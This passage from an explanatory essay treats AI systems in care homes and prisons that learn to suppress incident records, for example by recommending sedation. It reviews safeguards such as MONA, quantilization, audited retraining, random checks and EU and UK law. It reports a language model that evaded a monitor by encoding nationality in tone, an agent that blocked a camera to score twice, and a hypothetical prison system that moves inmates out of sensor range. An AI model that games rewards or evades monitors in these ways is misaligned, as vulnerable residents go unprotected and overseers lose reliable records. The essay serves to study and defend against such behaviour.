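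The other simulation used Krueger and colleagues' news recommender and treated users' preferences as the delicate part. The objective slowed the change in those preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

If a developer removes the credit for sedation without penalising it, giving a sedative scores the same as doing nothing. A small advantage elsewhere, such as saving staff time, could still lead the system to choose sedation, so the developer would also need to set a limit on it.

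The calculation also needs a causal model of the ward. If an opioid cuts a resident's outbursts from 30 to 12, someone has to work out how much of the drop came from pain relief and how much from drowsiness. The Norwegian pain trial couldn't fully separate the two. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that experiments can't identify such effects over more than one step without further assumptions.

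The choice of default also matters. One of their suggestions is to hold the delicate part at its starting state. If staff were already sedating the woman every evening when the system was installed, this default would make drowsiness the baseline. She would have about 3 outbursts a month with or without pain treatment, so the treatment would get almost no credit.

### Approval before the outcome

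Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training a system on one step at a time and leaving the long view to an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each situation *s*, the system learns to choose the action *a* with the highest value of

*r*_I(*s*, *a*) + *r*_A(*s*, *a*).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later events don't change the score. This could help with the problem in the first section, where a system that looked only 24 hours ahead learned to rate pain assessments as failures. An overseer who understood pain could approve an assessment before it had helped.

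In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively, so the tone of the rewritten text conveyed nationality without triggering the penalty. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality made no difference to its decisions.

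In another test, a simulated agent had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the block go in. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera with one of the blocks and then score twice, but the MONA agent didn't. An AI system in a prison might similarly learn to recommend that officers move a prisoner to a cell without sensors, which would lower the number of alarms the following week. Under MONA, the system would get no reward for that later drop.

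MONA doesn't help when a single step is enough to suppress incidents, as when a sedative keeps the log empty the same evening. The overseer's approval then has to outweigh the reward for a quiet log, so the interests of staff matter again. Suppose a sedative leads to no incidents tonight, a pain assessment leads to one, and each incident subtracts one point. A night worker alone with 20 residents rates the sedative 3 for future usefulness and the assessment 1, so the sedative totals 3 and the assessment 0. A pharmacist who doesn't work the shift rates the sedative 0 and the assessment 4, so the sedative totals 0 and the assessment 3.

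The overseer also has to judge before seeing the result. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did with each summary, the hidden use of nationality returned. A pharmacist who read the morning's incident log before giving her ratings could reintroduce the same problem. The system would still have an incentive to make its suggestions sound good to her.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it may reduce performance and developers can still catch most exploits by monitoring. They make an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures are intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. Advice on sedating people who can't complain seems to be such a case.

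### Optimising less

The camera experiment also tested a compromise between looking one step ahead and looking all the way ahead, in which the agent looked a few steps ahead. Looking further ahead tended to improve performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Because the researchers knew what the exploit looked like, they could still find a number of steps that avoided it. A developer on a ward might learn that the system looked too far ahead only after it had harmed someone.

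Quantilization can limit suppression by having the system rank the responses staff already use by expected reward, then pick at random from the best-scoring fraction. Suppose staff sedate on 2% of the evenings when a patient is distressed, and sedation always scores best. If the system picks from the top tenth of responses, a fifth of those are sedation, so it would recommend sedation on 20% of those evenings. That is ten times as often as staff use it, but a system that always picked the highest-scoring response would recommend it on all of them. If staff already sedated on 10% of those evenings, the top tenth would consist entirely of sedation and the method would give no protection.

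### Freezing the system between audits

A developer can also stop the software from learning while it is in use. The home uses a fixed version and stores its records, and outside clinicians review a sample before each retraining, perhaps twice a year. If staff logged no incidents on an evening when they had sedated the woman with the bad hip, the reviewers would label that evening as sedation, not success.

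Reviewed examples need protection from live data, as Osei's robot shows. Osei had given it demonstrations of dirt going properly into the bin, because it was unlikely to discover that long sequence of actions by chance. In an early version, the demonstrations shared a store with the robot's own experience, which gradually overwrote them, and the robot's real performance fell back towards that of the robot that hid dirt. Osei then kept the 20 demonstration runs in a separate store and drew half of every training batch from them.

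Freezing the system achieves little if the developer later retrains it on the same unaudited logs, because it still learns the same lesson, only more slowly. Deleting obviously bad examples isn't enough either, since models in the chat experiments still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that a filter had let through. Reviewers would have to correct the labels, including those on evenings that look uneventful.

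### Independent records and random checks

All these methods depend on records, and the staff who write them may gain from a low incident count. Staff don't control pharmacy and hospital records, but those don't show how often a resident shouted, so auditors also need to visit.

Suppose auditors pick a resident and a night at random, then compare the incident log with healthcare notes, interviews and any CCTV. If 5% of such checks would reveal an unrecorded event, the chance that *n* independent checks all find nothing is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one,

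0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The auditors need 59 checks. Rarer omissions take many more.

| Share of checks that would reveal an unrecorded event | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the auditors overlook half of the events, the 5% becomes 2.5% and they need 119 checks. Finding one event is also weak evidence of how common omissions are. Estimating a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points would take roughly 460 checks. The nights must be random and unannounced, because staff who expected a visit could keep perfect records for that night alone.

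Random checks make penalties for poor reporting more effective. In the earlier calculation, officials found one in 20 hidden failures, so the extra fine for hiding one had to be more than 19 times the original fine. If checks let them find one in four, an extra fine of just over three times the original would be enough.

The Brook House Inquiry recommended checks on self-reported information and penalties for poor reporting. Serco's contract to run Brook House includes a performance measure for failing to report serious incidents. But from July 2021 the Home Office waived penalties for several other failures, including on staffing levels and training, because it had asked Serco to send staff to asylum hotels. Serco still had to report these failures. The waiver may have made Serco's reports more honest, since it was no longer penalised for the failures it reported, but it also removed the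 financial reason to fix the staffing.

Auditors should report results separately for people who can't complain. Suppose observers in a care home find signs of untreated pain in 8 of the 80 residents who can complain and 10 of the 20 who can't, or 18% overall. After the home starts using an AI system, the figures are 4 and 12. The overall rate has fallen to 16%, but more of the residents who can't complain show signs of untreated pain. In a group of only 20, a rise from 10 to 12 could be due to chance, so auditors would need to combine data from several homes or months before drawing conclusions.

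### What the law requires

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies where the aim or effect is to significantly impair their behaviour, potentially causing substantial harm, according to *The AI Act explained* by the Dutch law firm Holla. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

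The ban covers a system's effect as well as its purpose, so a developer couldn't escape it just by showing that nobody meant to harm residents. It is less clear whether software that advises a care worker to give a sedative "exploits" the resident's dementia, or whether being in prison counts as a specific social situation. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says that each case needs its own assessment.

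The Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the timetable, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, including law enforcement and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A prison's violence predictor might fall under the earlier date and a sedation adviser under the later one, depending on their exact purpose. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

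The AI Act doesn't apply to English hospitals, but the *Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018* requires one "responsible person" at each unit to record staff's use of force. Each entry must give the reason, type, duration and outcome, the names of the staff, and any efforts to avoid using force. Under the government's statutory guidance, force includes physical restraint, chemical restraint and isolation. These records would give a developer much of the data needed for a limit on restrictive practices.

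The Act has two weaknesses as a safeguard for a learning system. Staff needn't record force that government guidance defines as "negligible", so a system penalised for recorded force would favour force that staff classify as negligible. The responsible person must also be employed by the health organisation that runs the unit, so the record isn't independent.

The Act requires yearly national statistics that break down the use of force by characteristics such as age, race and disability, and by whether the patient has a learning disability or autism. According to the foreword to the guidance for NHS organisations and police, recorded force had reached an all-time high, partly because of better recording. A developer who based a limit on older records might therefore set it below the level of force staff were actually using, and then mistake a rise caused by better recording for a breach.

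### Cost, delay and the harm of standing still

At half an hour each, 59 checks would take nearly 30 hours per home. Looking for omissions that show up in only 1% of checks would take about 150 hours. A small home might reasonably prefer to spend that time on its residents. A regulator could spread the checks across all of a provider's homes, but a clean result for the group could hide one bad home.

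Safeguards can also slow improvement. Osei's penalised robot delivered only two of the four loads, while a hand-written policy that always used the bin averaged 3.6 loads across 20 other layouts. On a ward, an undelivered load could correspond to a patient whose pain nobody treats.

Freezing a system is most harmful when the current version is bad. Suppose a falls sensor misses three falls a month because of an error that live learning would correct within a week. If the next retraining is six months away, the sensor will miss 18 falls before then. But developers can stop automatic learning and still let people correct an urgent fault or switch the system off, much as OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. Someone has to notice the fault first, which again requires independent checks.

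A home that already sedates too many people would gain little from a system that must stay close to what its staff do, or from a cap on sedation set at the current level. A system with more freedom might learn that treating pain works better than sedation. The case for letting software experiment is fairly good when mistakes are quick to spot and easy to undo, as with the timing of a reminder to offer someone a drink. It is much weaker for sedatives and locked doors, because the person harmed may be unable to tell anyone.
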